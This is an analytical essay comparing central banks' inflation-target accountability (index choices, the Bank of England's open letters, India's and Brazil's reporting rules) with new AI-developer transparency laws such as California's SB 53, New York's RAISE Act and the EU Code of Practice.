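Money and Banking argues that the Fed's 2% target is still poorly matched to its inflation index. By current estimates, the CPI overstates the rise in the cost of living by about 0.85 percentage points a year and the PCE index by about 0.5. A reading of 2% therefore means true inflation of about 1.15% on the CPI and 1.5% on the PCE index. If the Fed moved its target to the more familiar CPI and kept it at 2%, it would tighten its goal by about a third of a percentage point, perhaps unintentionally.

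In August 2020 the Fed kept its index and its 2% target but changed the period over which the target applied. Inflation had mostly been below 2% for years, and the Fed said it would now aim for an average of 2% over time, letting inflation run moderately above 2% for a while after a long shortfall. It did not specify how many years the average covered. If inflation is 1.5% for four years and 4% in the fifth, the five-year average is 2%, but the average over the last two years is 2.75%. A central bank that has not fixed the period can describe this record as either a success or an overshoot.

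The Fed dropped this strategy in August 2025 and returned to aiming for 2% without making up for past shortfalls. By then, average inflation over the previous five years was well above 3%, so the change also removed an embarrassing comparison with the target. However, the 2020 wording had never promised to make up for overshoots, and the Fed announced both revisions after public reviews. The vagueness of the 2020 wording was more at fault than either revision.

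### Exclusions written in advance

When a central bank targets an index that includes mortgage interest, raising interest rates to reduce inflation also pushes the index up. If mortgage interest makes up 5% of household spending and a rate rise increases it by 20%, the index goes up by 1%. This is why Britain used RPIX, which, according to Brightmine's *Inflation measures explained*, ignores changes in mortgage costs when interest rates move.

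Sweden's central bank, the Riksbank, dealt with the same defect in 2017 by moving its target from the CPI to the CPIF, which is the CPI calculated as if mortgage rates had not changed. It kept the goal at 2% because it reasoned that the two measures should grow at about the same pace once interest rates settle. The Riksbank made this decision itself, which is a weaker arrangement than Britain's, but it had already been guiding its policy by the CPIF for years. It also had little to gain from the change at that time, because inflation was close to 2% on both measures. Outsiders would have had much more reason for suspicion if it had switched during the long period of below-target inflation earlier in the decade, when CPIF inflation was nearer the target than CPI inflation.

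In March 1990, New Zealand's finance minister and the governor of its Reserve Bank signed the country's first agreement on inflation. It set a target range of 0–2% and listed the kinds of shock that could excuse a miss. These included changes in sales taxes and government charges, large movements in import or export prices, and crises such as a natural disaster or an outbreak of livestock disease.

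Listing the excuses beforehand prevents a central bank from inventing new ones, but it doesn't settle how much inflation each excuse can account for. Some of these amounts are easy for anyone to calculate and check. If a sales tax on all goods rises from 10% to 12.5% and shops pass it on in full, prices rise by about 2.3%, so headline inflation of 3.8% corresponds to 1.5% without the tax increase. The effect of higher oil prices is much harder to estimate, because oil affects transport, plastics and eventually wages, so the estimate depends on a model of the economy.

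New Zealand's Reserve Bank made these calculations itself and published the result as "underlying" inflation, so it was computing the figure that others used to judge it. Walsh's complaint that New Zealand had redefined inflation to stay within its range was about this kind of measure. In 1997 a new agreement moved the target to a series from the national statistics office. An AI developer could similarly list its reasons for discounting a high score, such as finding the test questions in a model's training data. The list would protect the developer's credibility only if outsiders could also check how much it discounted the score.

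### India's scheduled review

Under Indian law, the government sets the inflation target "in terms of the Consumer Price Index, once in every five ...", in consultation with the Reserve Bank of India (quoted in The Leap Blog, 2025). The government chose 4% in 2016, with a tolerance of two percentage points either side, and in 2021 kept that target until March 2026.

Before the second review, the Reserve Bank of India published a discussion paper, *Review of Monetary Policy Framework* (2025), which asked the public whether headline or core inflation would be the better guide for monetary policy. Food makes up almost half of India's index, so a bad monsoon can raise headline inflation even when demand, which interest rates affect, hasn't changed.

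The main argument for targeting headline inflation is about fairness as well as accuracy. Food accounts for less than half of average household spending but more than half of spending by the poorest households, as Punjab Kesari's *Inflation in India to be narrowed to 1%* (2025) notes. A core target would ignore most of what those households buy. Ranade (2025), in *RBI Should Not Abandon Headline Inflation as Its Target*, argued that switching to core could damage the central bank's credibility while the existing regime was working well. Kumar (2025), in *If it Ain't Broke, Don't Fix it*, would also keep the framework, but suggested adding a clearly defined escape clause for exceptional circumstances, which would bring India closer to New Zealand's original agreement.

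The choice of index needed a fixed timetable because changing it could alter whether inflation met the target. In mid-2024, when a government economic survey suggested leaving food out of the target, headline inflation was about 5% and core inflation about 3%, so switching to core would have turned an overshoot into an undershoot. By July 2025, falling food prices had reduced headline inflation to about 1.6%, below the bottom of the range, while core inflation was around 4%, almost exactly on target. Under Indian law, as PRS explains, the central bank has officially failed if inflation is outside the range for three consecutive quarters, so the choice of index could determine whether it had failed.

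The law sets the date of the review, so nobody could accuse the central bank of raising the subject at a convenient time. The government can still choose a convenient answer, but critics know in advance when they can object, and the central bank published the question months before the government had to decide.

### The trimmed mean and the Federal Reserve in 2026

America had no such timetable in April 2026, when Kevin Warsh, then the nominee for Fed chairman, told senators that he preferred "trimmed averages" as a guide to underlying inflation. PCE inflation had been above 2% for five years. Brookings warned that switching metrics at such a time could look like moving the goal posts. An economist quoted by CNN (2026) thought markets might call it "ludicrous" if Warsh pointed to the lowest available measure.

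Fortune's *Kevin Warsh's first big press conference shines a spotlight on confusion* (2026) gives headline PCE inflation for June 2026 as 3.7%, core as 3.3% and the Dallas Fed's trimmed mean as 2.2%. Switching from headline to the trimmed mean would have reduced the measured overshoot of the 2% target from 1.7 percentage points to 0.2.

Warsh had respectable reasons for liking the trimmed mean. Between 2005 and 2018, its first estimates averaged 1.78%, almost the same as headline inflation at 1.77%, while core inflation averaged 1.61%. In Money and Banking's test, it was also slightly closer to the trend than core inflation over three months. It had usually been higher than core inflation, so it was not designed to make the Fed's record look better.

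However, the trimmed mean works worst when inflation is changing. When prices surged in 2021, the largest rises were further from the average than the largest falls, and the Dallas Fed's uneven trim corrected in the wrong direction. The Cleveland Fed estimates that the trimmed mean understated the trend by about 0.35 points at the end of that year. Tariffs produced a similar pattern in 2025 and 2026. A Dallas Fed economist told Reuters in May that policymakers should look at many measures and that the bank had no plans to change its method.

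The Dallas Fed last set the cut-offs for its trimmed mean in 2009, using data going back to 1977. The Boston Fed's *Cutting through the Noise* (2026) recalculates the trimmed mean with newer data and with a correction for current conditions. For September 2026, its versions ranged from 2.3% to 2.5%, compared with 2.3% for the Dallas measure and 3.1% for core inflation. The outdated cut-offs therefore explain little of the gap between the Dallas measure and core inflation. Most of it comes from discarding extreme price rises at all. Whether it is right to discard them depends on whether they will spread. Another drawback of the trimmed mean as a public target is that part of the Fed produces it.

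Once in office, Warsh at first left open how the Fed would measure inflation. At his June press conference, he ruled out any review of the 2% goal until the Fed had met it (Federal Reserve, *Transcript of Chairman Warsh's Press Conference*, 2026). But he also appointed groups of outside experts to examine the Fed's methods, including how it measures inflation. The 2% figure was therefore protected while the index could still change, and changing the index can loosen a target as effectively as raising the number. In July he said there was "no soft inflation target", but that statement still did not specify the measure.

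On 28 August, Warsh (2026) called 2% on the PCE index "a firm, fixed target" in *In Our Time* and said that the experts' recommendations would not affect current decisions. An analyst quoted in Morningstar's *Warsh sounds hawkish, but will there be a September US rate hike?* thought this cleared up confusion that his July remarks had caused. For underlying inflation, Warsh now cited the share of items whose prices had risen by more than 3% in a year, which was 54%, compared with 32% in the two decades before the pandemic. He had replaced a gauge that made inflation look almost solved with one that made it look persistent, which is the opposite of what someone would do to make the results look better.

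Sahm (2026), in *Stuck in Place*, objects that the new gauge uses an arbitrary 3% cut-off, counts small items as much as large ones, and does not show how far inflation is from 2%. She agrees with a reader who complained that "underlying inflation" has no clear definition, so outsiders cannot check a promise to keep raising interest rates until it falls.

Canada's central bank targets headline CPI inflation and says that its core measures are an operational guide to reaching the target, not a replacement for it. Money and Banking recommends that the Fed explain its measures in the same way, publish its trimming choices, and warn the public when they stop working. Under this arrangement, a central bank can change its internal gauges as often as the evidence requires, because the public judges it by the headline target.

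The Fed's experts had not settled how to measure inflation by early December 2026, when PCE inflation was 3.8%. Sahm wrote that the Fed was widely expected to raise interest rates the following week, which would have been much harder to justify if its official measure had been the trimmed mean.

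## Open letters when inflation misses its target

A fixed index and a published target let everyone see when inflation misses, but they don't require the central bank to explain why. Britain added that requirement in 1997, when it gave the Bank of England control over interest rates. If inflation strays too far from the target, the Governor must write the Chancellor a public letter explaining the miss and what the Bank will do about it. Brazil and India later adopted their own rules requiring an explanation.

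### What the Governor must do

The Chancellor sets the target, and the law requires the Treasury to restate it at least once a year. Financial News' *Healey confirms 2% inflation target for MPC* (2026) reports that John Healey, the present Chancellor, confirmed the target at 2%, as measured by the CPI, in October 2026.

A letter is required when inflation over the past twelve months is more than one percentage point above or below the target. The statistics office publishes the rate to one decimal place, so this means 3.1% or more, or 0.9% or less. Inflation was 3.0% in February 2026, which required no letter, and rose to 3.3% in March, which did.

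According to HM Treasury's *HMT open letters between the Governor of the Bank of England*, the letter should give the reasons for the miss, the outlook for inflation, the action the Bank's Monetary Policy Committee is taking, and how soon the committee intends to return inflation to the target. It should also explain how the committee has weighed inflation against output, since a faster return usually means more job losses, and how its approach meets the government's objectives.

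In 2007 the Bank published the first letter together with the inflation figure that triggered it. Since January 2015 the Bank has held the letter until the committee's next meeting (Parallel Parliament, *Thursday 15th January 2015*, 2015). Under the current rule, it publishes the letter with the minutes of that meeting. If the figure comes out after the meeting has begun but before the minutes appear, the Governor has seven days. According to the Treasury, the committee needs the delay to agree on a strategy. But the letter can be out of date by the time it is published. The one published on 18 December 2025 concerned October's figure of 3.6%, and the statistics office had reported 3.2% for November the day before.

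If inflation is still more than a percentage point from the target after three months, the Governor writes again. The Chancellor replies, and in recent exchanges the two letters have appeared on the same day. HM Treasury (2024) also suggests in its remit that the Governor send a copy to the chair of the Treasury Committee, the group of MPs that questions the Bank.

The Bank therefore does not decide whether a letter is due. It cannot avoid one by pointing to core inflation or a trimmed mean, because the remit specifies the index and another body computes it. The exchange of letters also reveals errors in the data. The Chancellor's reply in June 2025, HM Treasury's *CPI inflation* (2025), noted that a mistake over vehicle tax had overstated April's figure of 3.5% by 0.1 points, and that 3.4% would still have required a letter.

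### The letters of April 2007 and April 2026

Mervyn King, then Governor, wrote the first letter in April 2007, after inflation reached 3.1% in March. He attributed most of the rise to food prices and household gas and electricity bills. He also cited strong growth in spending, which interest rates influence, but did not concede that the Bank had set rates wrongly. The committee had raised its rate three times since the previous August, to 5.25%. King expected inflation to fall back within months as energy companies cut household bills.

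Inflation fell as the letter had predicted, to 1.9% by July, and stayed close to 2% for the rest of the year. The Bank raised its rate twice more, to 5.75%, but interest rates work too slowly to explain much of such a quick fall. The letter's accuracy is better evidence that King diagnosed the causes correctly than that the Bank brought inflation down. By May 2008 inflation was 3.3%, and he had to write again.

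On 30 April 2026, the current Governor, Bailey (2026), wrote to explain inflation of 3.3%. His account of the causes focused mostly on the war in the Middle East. Shipping through the Strait of Hormuz had slowed, and British petrol had risen from 130 pence a litre in February to about 157 pence in April. But by his own figures, energy directly added only 0.3 points to March's inflation. Without it, the rate would have been about 3%, still a full point above target. Bailey did report that services inflation was 4.5% and was "also contributing materially" to the overshoot. He linked part of this to restaurant and café prices, which may have been catching up with the cost of food.

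The letter was lopsided in assigning responsibility. Bailey gave monetary policy some of the credit for the earlier slowdown in prices and wages, but did not consider whether interest rates had been too low to return inflation to target. He may have been right not to blame rates, since before the war began the Bank had expected inflation to fall to around 2% from April, but the letter still left out the case against the Bank's own decisions.

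The committee left its rate at 3.75% and stood "ready to act as necessary". Bailey promised a return to 2% inflation "in the medium term". He listed factors the committee considers when choosing a horizon, such as how long a shock lasts and how quickly interest rates take effect, but he did not give a specific horizon. Nor did he explain how much extra inflation the committee was accepting to protect output. He therefore gave only an outline of two of the five things the Treasury asks for.

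The near-term forecast was much more specific. Bailey wrote that inflation would average 3.1% in the second quarter and 3.3% in the third, with the third-quarter figure 1.4 percentage points higher than the Bank had projected in February. Giving the old forecast beside the new one, as a declared revision must, lets readers see how wrong the Bank had been.

The new forecast was fairly accurate. Inflation was 2.8% at the time of the June meeting, according to RegAlert's *Monetary Policy Summary and minutes of the Monetary Policy Committee meeting* (2026), so its second-quarter figure was probably a little high. The Resolution Foundation's *Inflation tops 3 per cent, with more to come* gives 2.9% for July and 3.1% for August. Inflation was 3.5% in September, so the third-quarter average was just under 3.2%.

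The outlook beyond that worsened. In July the committee voted six to three to keep its rate at 3.75%, according to the Bank of England's *Bank Rate maintained at 3.75%* (2026). It raised the rate to 4% only in November, six months after the letter. By then, the Bank's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) forecast inflation of around 5% by the middle of 2027. The Bank again promised a return to target "in the medium term". It had never attached a date to that phrase, so it could postpone the return without announcing that it had done so.

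### Forty letters and their forecasts

Financial News' *Bank of England tells MPs annual remit setting is atypical* (2026) reports that in 1998 the economist Charlie Bean, who later joined the Bank, estimated that inflation would be more than a point from target, enough to require a letter, perhaps 40% to 60% of the time. The Bank did not write its first letter until ten years after the system began, partly because of the choice of index. It would have had to write several letters in 2000 if its target had already been based on the CPI.

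Since 2007, governors have written a little over forty letters: fourteen by King, fewer than ten by Mark Carney and about twenty by Bailey. Roughly a quarter were about inflation that was too low, mostly in 2015–16 and during the pandemic. The latest is dated 17 September 2026, after inflation was 3.1% in August. There has been about one letter for every three of the roughly 118 quarters since 1997, which is not far below Bean's range. The long initial period without letters made the regime look more successful than it later proved. If the Bank's November forecast is right, Bailey will have to write a letter every three months until at least the middle of 2027.

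Letters come in runs. A trading calendar, *UK BOE Inflation Letter*, lists eight between June 2023 and April 2026, with none in the fifteen months after March 2024. Within a run, each letter gives readers a chance to check the last one's forecast:

| Letter | Inflation that required it | The Bank's forecast at the time | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2007 | 3.1% | Back near 2% within months | 1.9% in July 2007 |
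| September 2021 | 3.2% | Slightly above 4% at the end of 2021 | 5.4% in December 2021, 11.1% in October 2022 |
| September 2025 | 3.8% | A peak of 4.0% in September, then 3.6% by the end of the year | A peak of 3.8%, then 3.2% in November |
| April 2026 | 3.3% | An average of 3.3% in the third quarter | 3.2% |

The September 2021 forecast was a serious failure. Russia's invasion of Ukraine explains much of the 11.1%, but inflation had already passed the forecast by December, two months before the invasion. The September 2025 forecast was too high, which made the Bank's prospects look worse than they were. Four letters are too few to establish a pattern, but they don't suggest that governors routinely choose flattering numbers.

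The September 2025 letter is also an example of candour towards its recipient. The Financial Times' *BoE holds interest rates at 4% and slows ‘quantitative tightening’* reports that Bailey partly blamed higher payroll taxes and a jump in the minimum wage for delaying the slowdown in labour costs. Both were policies of the government he was writing to. A governor who needed the Chancellor's goodwill for each interest-rate decision might have left them out. But mentioning them also shifted some blame away from the Bank, so it can be read as an excuse rather than a sign of independence.

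### India's unpublished report and Brazil's two tests

If inflation stays outside India's target range for three consecutive quarters, the Reserve Bank of India must report to the government on the causes, the remedies and how long it expects to take to bring inflation back to target. The law does not require anyone to publish the report.

Inflation was above 6%, the top of the range, in each of the first three quarters of 2022. The central bank's monetary policy committee held an extra meeting that November to discuss its report, which was then sent to the government. Shaktikanta Das, then Governor, declined to release it, arguing that it was a communication to the government and not his to publish. A minister later told parliament that the law made no provision for publication. Officials may write more frankly in private. But when inflation fell below 6% that same November, outsiders could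 not tell whether the central bank had predicted this, or by what date it had promised to bring inflation back into the range.

An earlier episode shows how a central bank can avoid the duty altogether. During the lockdown of April and May 2020, Indian statisticians could not collect prices normally and filled the gaps with estimates. In August, when inflation had been above 6% for two of the three consecutive quarters that count as a failure, the committee decided to treat April and May as a break in the series. Inflation was above 6% in the third quarter too, but the central bank never declared a failure. The committee had a respectable statistical reason to distrust the estimates, but it was judging its own performance and already knew that inflation had been too high for two quarters.

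Brazil's central bank has had to publish its letters since 1999. Until the end of 2024, the test was whether inflation over the calendar year finished inside a tolerance range. The bank failed it eight times, including once, in 2017, because inflation was too low. Only the year-end result counted, so inflation could be far too high for months without requiring a letter, as long as it fell back into the range by the end of December.

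Since January 2025 the bank has had a continuous target of 3%, with a tolerance of 1.5 points on either side. It must publish an open letter when twelve-month inflation has been outside that range for six months in a row. It wrote two letters in 2025, one in January under the old test and one in July under the new one. In July it gave a date that anyone could check, saying it expected inflation to be back inside the range by the end of March 2026. Inflation returned to the range in November 2025.

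The design of the test has a large effect on how often a bank must explain itself. Suppose that inflation is half a point below the upper limit in January and December, and one point above it in all ten months between. The same year would produce very different amounts of explanation under each rule:

| Rule | What starts the duty | Who receives the explanation | Must it be public? | Explanations due for the invented year |
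|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | One month more than a point from target, then every three months | Chancellor | Yes | Four |
| India | Three consecutive quarterly averages outside the range | Government | No | One |
| Brazil to 2024 | The calendar year ends outside the range | Finance minister | Yes | None |
| Brazil from 2025 | Six consecutive months outside the range | Finance minister | Yes | One |

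The British rule catches a problem soonest but also requires letters about brief misses. Brazil's new rule filters those out, but a single month just inside the range restarts the count, a weakness the old rule did not have. Brazilian inflation was 4.56% in January 2025, against a limit of 4.5%. If it had been a tenth of a percentage point lower, the July letter would not have been due until August.

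### What makes people believe a central bank

For *Central-Bank Credibility* (2000), Alan Blinder, the former vice-chairman of the Federal Reserve, sent a questionnaire to the heads of 127 central banks and received 84 replies, along with 53 from academic economists. He asked them to rate several ways of building credibility. The central bankers gave the highest rating to a record of honesty, meaning that a bank's deeds match its words, and rated independence almost as high. Transparency came lower but still scored well. Binding rules and contracts that reward or punish the central banker, which theorists had spent two decades refining, came last.

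The respondents had an interest in the answer, since independence and a good reputation are more pleasant than a contract with penalties. The survey also shows only that practitioners think honesty works, not that it does. But it suggests that a letter might be useful because a central bank must put its words in writing before it can build a record of matching deeds to them.

In *Does Inflation Targeting Anchor Long-Run Inflation Expectations?*, Gürkaynak, Levin and Swanson (2010) compared the interest rates on ordinary government bonds with those on bonds whose payments rise with inflation. The difference is the compensation that investors want for inflation. If an ordinary bond pays 5% and an indexed one pays 2.5%, the compensation is 2.5 percentage points. The economists isolated the compensation for inflation many years ahead, long after any current shock should have faded.

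They then tested whether this distant compensation moved on days when economic news surprised the markets. If investors are confident that the central bank will bring inflation back to target, an unexpectedly strong employment report should not change the inflation they expect in ten years. In the United States, which had no official target at the time, distant compensation responded strongly to such news. Before the Bank of England became independent in 1997, distant compensation in Britain was about as sensitive as in the United States, but it showed no such sensitivity afterwards. In Sweden, which had a target throughout the study period, it did not respond.

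This is the best evidence that a target can produce anchored expectations, because the British comparison holds the country constant and daily data make it hard for slower changes to interfere. But inflation compensation includes a premium for inflation risk as well as the expected rate, so it can stay steady for reasons other than trust. Britain also changed several things at once in 1997: the Bank gained its independence, a new committee began to publish its votes, and the letter duty took effect.

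The letters themselves are unlikely to have steadied inflation expectations, because the three economists circulated a first version of their study in 2006, before any governor had written a letter. The prospect of having to write may have disciplined the Bank, but investors had not yet seen an explanation they could judge. Sweden's central bank had no comparable duty, and expectations there were just as steady.

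### Whether targets did anything at all

Laurence Ball and Niamh Sheridan gave the most influential sceptical answer in *Does Inflation Targeting Matter?*, an early 2000s study of twenty rich countries, seven of which had adopted inflation targets. Inflation had fallen more in those seven, but it had also started higher there, and countries with unusually bad figures tend to improve whether or not they adopt a target.

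A simple comparison cannot separate the effect of a target from the effect of a country's starting point. Suppose that one country's inflation falls from 8% to 2% after it adopts a target, while another's falls from 4% to 2% without one. The first country's inflation has fallen by four points more, but both end at 2%. Ball and Sheridan therefore estimated how much improvement each country's starting point would predict, and found that targeters had mostly done no better than that on inflation, growth or long-term interest rates. Lower long-term rates would have been a sign that investors trusted the targeters more.

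Mark Gertler, commenting on the study, objected to the comparison group because several of the thirteen countries without a formal target, such as the United States, were running policy much as if they had one. If so, finding no difference between the groups does not show that inflation targeting is ineffective, though it suggests that the formal label mattered less than the policy.

Other economists replied with different data. Levin, Natalucci and Piger (2004) examined long-term inflation forecasts instead of inflation itself, and found that these followed past inflation in economies without a target but hardly did in those with one. Gonçalves and Salles (2008) applied Ball and Sheridan's method to 36 emerging economies and found that those with inflation targets had reduced both inflation and the volatility of growth by more than their starting points predicted. Even that result is open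 to dispute, because Brito and Bystedt (2010) used a different statistical method on emerging economies and found no clear benefit.

These findings conflict less than they appear to. Ball and Sheridan studied countries where voters, independent central banks and past experience already kept inflation in check, so a formal target could add little. In a country whose central bank has a poor record, announcing a target that outsiders can check may add more. The Treasury Committee's *Is the framework for Bank of England independence still fit for purpose* (2026) reports that British inflation averaged 2.5% after independence and 7.3% in the thirty years before it. That can't settle the matter, because it is the kind of before-and-after comparison that Ball and Sheridan warned about.

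### Expectations after 2021

The inflation of 2021 to 2023 was the hardest test these arrangements had faced. In Britain, inflation peaked at 11.1% in October 2022, nine percentage points above the target. In the Bank of England's survey of the public that August, the median respondent expected inflation of 4.9% over the next year but expected it to fall to 3.1% in five years' time.

American expectations behaved similarly. Inflation reached 9.1% in June 2022, but in the University of Michigan's survey, households that expected more than 5% inflation over the coming year expected only about 3% five to ten years ahead. The Federal Reserve had adopted a numerical target by then, but its chairman has no duty to write a letter when inflation misses it. This suggests that targets and a long record of low inflation, rather than letters, kept long-term expectations low, although a comparison of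 two countries can't prove it.

British opinion of the Bank itself fared much worse. By August 2023, the share of people dissatisfied with how it was controlling inflation exceeded the satisfied share by 21 percentage points, the worst result since the survey began. Bailey had by then written eight quarterly letters in a row, but they did not protect the Bank's popularity, and perhaps they should not have. People apparently still believed that inflation would come down, but thought the Bank had done its job badly.

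The Bank no longer assumes that inflation expectations will stay steady. In its November 2026 report, it warned that five years of high inflation may have made firms quicker to raise prices, and workers quicker to seek higher pay, when energy becomes more expensive. Expectations that stayed steady after one large miss of the target may be less stable after several.

### Whether the letters have become routine excuses

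No study appears to have isolated the effect of the letters from the effects of the inflation target, the Bank's independence and its other publications. The timing makes this difficult. Letters now come out with the minutes, and often with an interest-rate decision and a new forecast, so nobody can tell which of them moved the markets. Before 2015, the letters came out with the inflation figures, which move markets on their own.

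A researcher could compare months in which inflation was 3.1% with months in which it was 3.0%. The economy is practically the same in both, but only 3.1% requires a letter, so a consistent difference in inflation expectations afterwards would suggest that the letter had an effect. However, few of Britain's forty-odd letters followed a figure so close to the threshold, and many of those were part of a run that had already started, so the sample may never be large enough.

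The letters' wording gives some support to critics who regard them as a ritual. Bailey (2025) introduced his September 2025 letter with a sentence about the outlook, the policy action and "other considerations required by the MPC's remit", and he used the same sentence in December and the following April. The letters usually list energy, food or some other outside force as the first cause. The Chancellor's replies tend to be courteous. The April 2026 reply, HM Treasury's *CPI inflation* (2026), thanked Bailey and restated his forecasts. It was published on the same day as his letter, so no outside expert had a chance to question the explanation first.

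Some repetition is useful because when a governor answers the same questions every time, readers can more easily notice when an answer changes or goes missing, as the horizon did in April 2026. Outside shocks also dominate the explanations partly because they cause most large misses. A good excuse is one the writer would have to abandon if the facts turned out differently, and the letters' short-term forecasts meet that standard much better than their promises about the medium term.

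The City AM opinion article *It's time to revisit Bank of England independence* proposes penalties for collective failure, possibly including the removal of the Governor or committee members. This would stop misses from being routine. But if any miss could lead to dismissal, the committee would have reason to cause a recession to offset an oil shock. If only blameworthy misses counted, the Governor would have reason to leave his own mistakes out of the letter. As a smaller reform, the Chancellor could use his existing power to treat a letter as incomplete until it states the horizon the remit requires. The Governor would then have to begin the next letter by saying whether the Bank had kept to that horizon.

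## Laws that require AI developers to publish and explain changes

The Governor of the Bank of England has to explain when inflation misses its target, using a measure that the Bank neither chose nor computes. AI developers, by contrast, still write their own thresholds and run most of their own tests, but lawmakers have begun to require them to publish their frameworks and explain changes. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. In the European Union, the AI Act imposes the duties, and a voluntary Code of Practice describes one way to meet them.

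Both state laws cover models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of the relevant duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten subjects, including "defining and assessing thresholds" for dangerous capabilities. The law does not require thresholds to be measurable or developers to name the test that will decide whether a model has reached one.

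A developer that makes a "material modification" to its framework has 30 days to publish the new text and a justification. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the law does not define the phrase, so the developer is the first to judge whether a change counts. The 30 days run from the change itself, so a developer can apply new wording to a model before outsiders have read it. Kydland and Prescott, by contrast, proposed a delay between announcing a rule and applying it.

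The duty covers only the framework. If a developer keeps its tests and cut-offs in an internal plan, it can replace them without changing the framework. A developer that puts more detail in its framework therefore has more changes to explain.

A large developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new model, and the report can be part of a system card. It summarizes the risk assessments made under the framework, their results and the involvement of outside evaluators. If the developer finds between releases that it has crossed a threshold, the law does not require a public report before the next release. Anthropic's finding of November 2026 about the pace of its research, for example, was not tied to any one release. The developer also sends California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its risk assessments for models used inside the company, normally every three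 months, and these stay confidential.

A ban on "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework is the provision best suited to catching metric switching. It exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Anthropic's statement in August that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2" would be a hard case, because it was accurate but did not reveal how close the estimate was to 2. The state would have to show that the statement misled readers about something that mattered, and Anthropic could reply that most of the relevant researchers at METR also leaned towards "not yet".

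The exception protects developers from penalties for honest mistakes, which gives them more reason to be honest. But a team that has convinced itself that the reassuring test is better also acts in good faith, so the state would have to argue that the team's statement was unreasonable.

Developers may redact their reports to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit. They must also keep the unredacted version for five years, so an investigator could later compare the two.

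Only the Attorney General can sue, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. According to a California Legislature analysis, late amendments cut the maximum from $10 million, added the good-faith exception and made the assessments of internal use confidential. A mid-2025 version, described in a California State Assembly analysis, would have required annual third-party audits from 2030, but the final law requires none.

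The fine alone is a weak deterrent because its $1 million cap is low compared with what a developer might gain. If switching a metric lets a developer release a model a month early and earn an extra $50 million, and there is a 10% chance of a penalty, the penalty would have to be at least $500 million to cancel the expected gain. At the same odds, a $1 million penalty cancels only gains of up to $100,000. The total fine could be higher if one report contains several violations, and a public lawsuit could cost a developer far more than the fine.

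Outsiders may also learn little about enforcement. The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex appears to have produced no public ruling. From 2027 the Attorney General must report each year on what whistleblowers have disclosed, but only in anonymized and aggregated form.

Those whistleblowers may still be the law's best source of evidence. The law protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, who are likely to know when a developer has changed the deciding test. However, it protects them only if they have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the law or created a specific and substantial danger, and replacing a test that the framework never mentioned may not meet either condition.

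### The Carnegie study of the first year

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) is a study of how California should apply SB 53, published a little over a year after the law passed. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace led the writing. According to the study, lawmakers may entrench rules that don't work if they act too early, but serious harm may come first if they wait for better evidence. SB 53 is meant to produce that evidence. Developers are trusted to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while government bodies verify their claims.

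A year earlier, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argued in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance. The group expected enforcement to depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The text of the law supports this criticism, because it gives state agencies summaries and incident reports but no new power to test a model or demand the full results of an evaluation.

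The Carnegie study also treats verification as unfinished. It says California will need to strengthen its ability to evaluate models, ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. It lists the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California is making as implementation begins. This choice may matter most for metric switching, because outsiders can't notice a change to a detail that a developer never published.

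The study is mainly a guide for the officials who apply the law, so it is better evidence of what remains undecided than of how well developers have complied. Its list of contributors also shows how small the field is. After finishing their work on the study, one writer joined the Office of Emergency Services, another joined Anthropic, and an adviser joined OpenAI.

### New York's version and its new office

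New York passed its RAISE Act in 2025 and rewrote it before it took effect. The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026) copies most of California's wording, including the 30-day limit, the transparency reports, and the ban on misleading statements with its good-faith exception. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the rewrite also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

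California's law requires a developer to explain how it "approaches" each subject, while New York's requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. A court or regulator might conclude that a New York framework has to name the tests behind a threshold, but New York's law does not specify how much detail is enough.

New York is also creating an office in its Department of Financial Services to carry out the law, and developers will pay for it. The office can write rules, and it may add reporting requirements if it finds they would help safety and transparency. It probably wouldn't need a new law to require developers to file their test plans. California's act gives no agency a comparable general power.

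Other proposals would go further. The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 10456* (2026), introduced in May, would require the office to set minimum standards for frameworks by July 2028. Another New York State Senate bill deals with outside verifiers, who would check whether a developer complies with its own framework. This check would be only as demanding as the framework, so if the framework calls for a holistic judgment, the verifier could confirm little more than that the developer made one.

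### The European Code of Practice

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the European Commission could not investigate or fine developers under them until 2 August 2026 (Soares, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, 2026). The Commission's AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate models itself and require corrective measures. *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (Wilson Sonsini, 2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so a developer with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million.

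Such a fine would be for breaking the Act. The Code is voluntary, and developers can show compliance with the Act in other ways, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes. But the Code is much more specific about thresholds than either state law.

The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires a developer to define "systemic risk tiers", which work like thresholds, for four main dangers: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and large-scale manipulation. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than the model has reached. The developer must also leave a safety margin, for example because its tests may not have revealed everything the model can do.

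METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows what a measurable tier might look like. A model reaches one of the framework's cybersecurity tiers if it can solve, with 50% reliability, challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. METR does not present the document as an ideal framework, and warns that the draft does not always specify how to measure the other tiers.

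A developer must have its framework in place within four weeks of notifying the Commission that a model falls under the strictest rules, and at least two weeks before release. Both deadlines can fall after the first test results. The Code's provisions on tiers and reports do not require the developer to name the deciding test before running it. They also let the developer update the framework later.

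Each update, however small, needs a version number, a date and an account of what changed and why. The developer must give the AI Office the full text within five business days of approving it.

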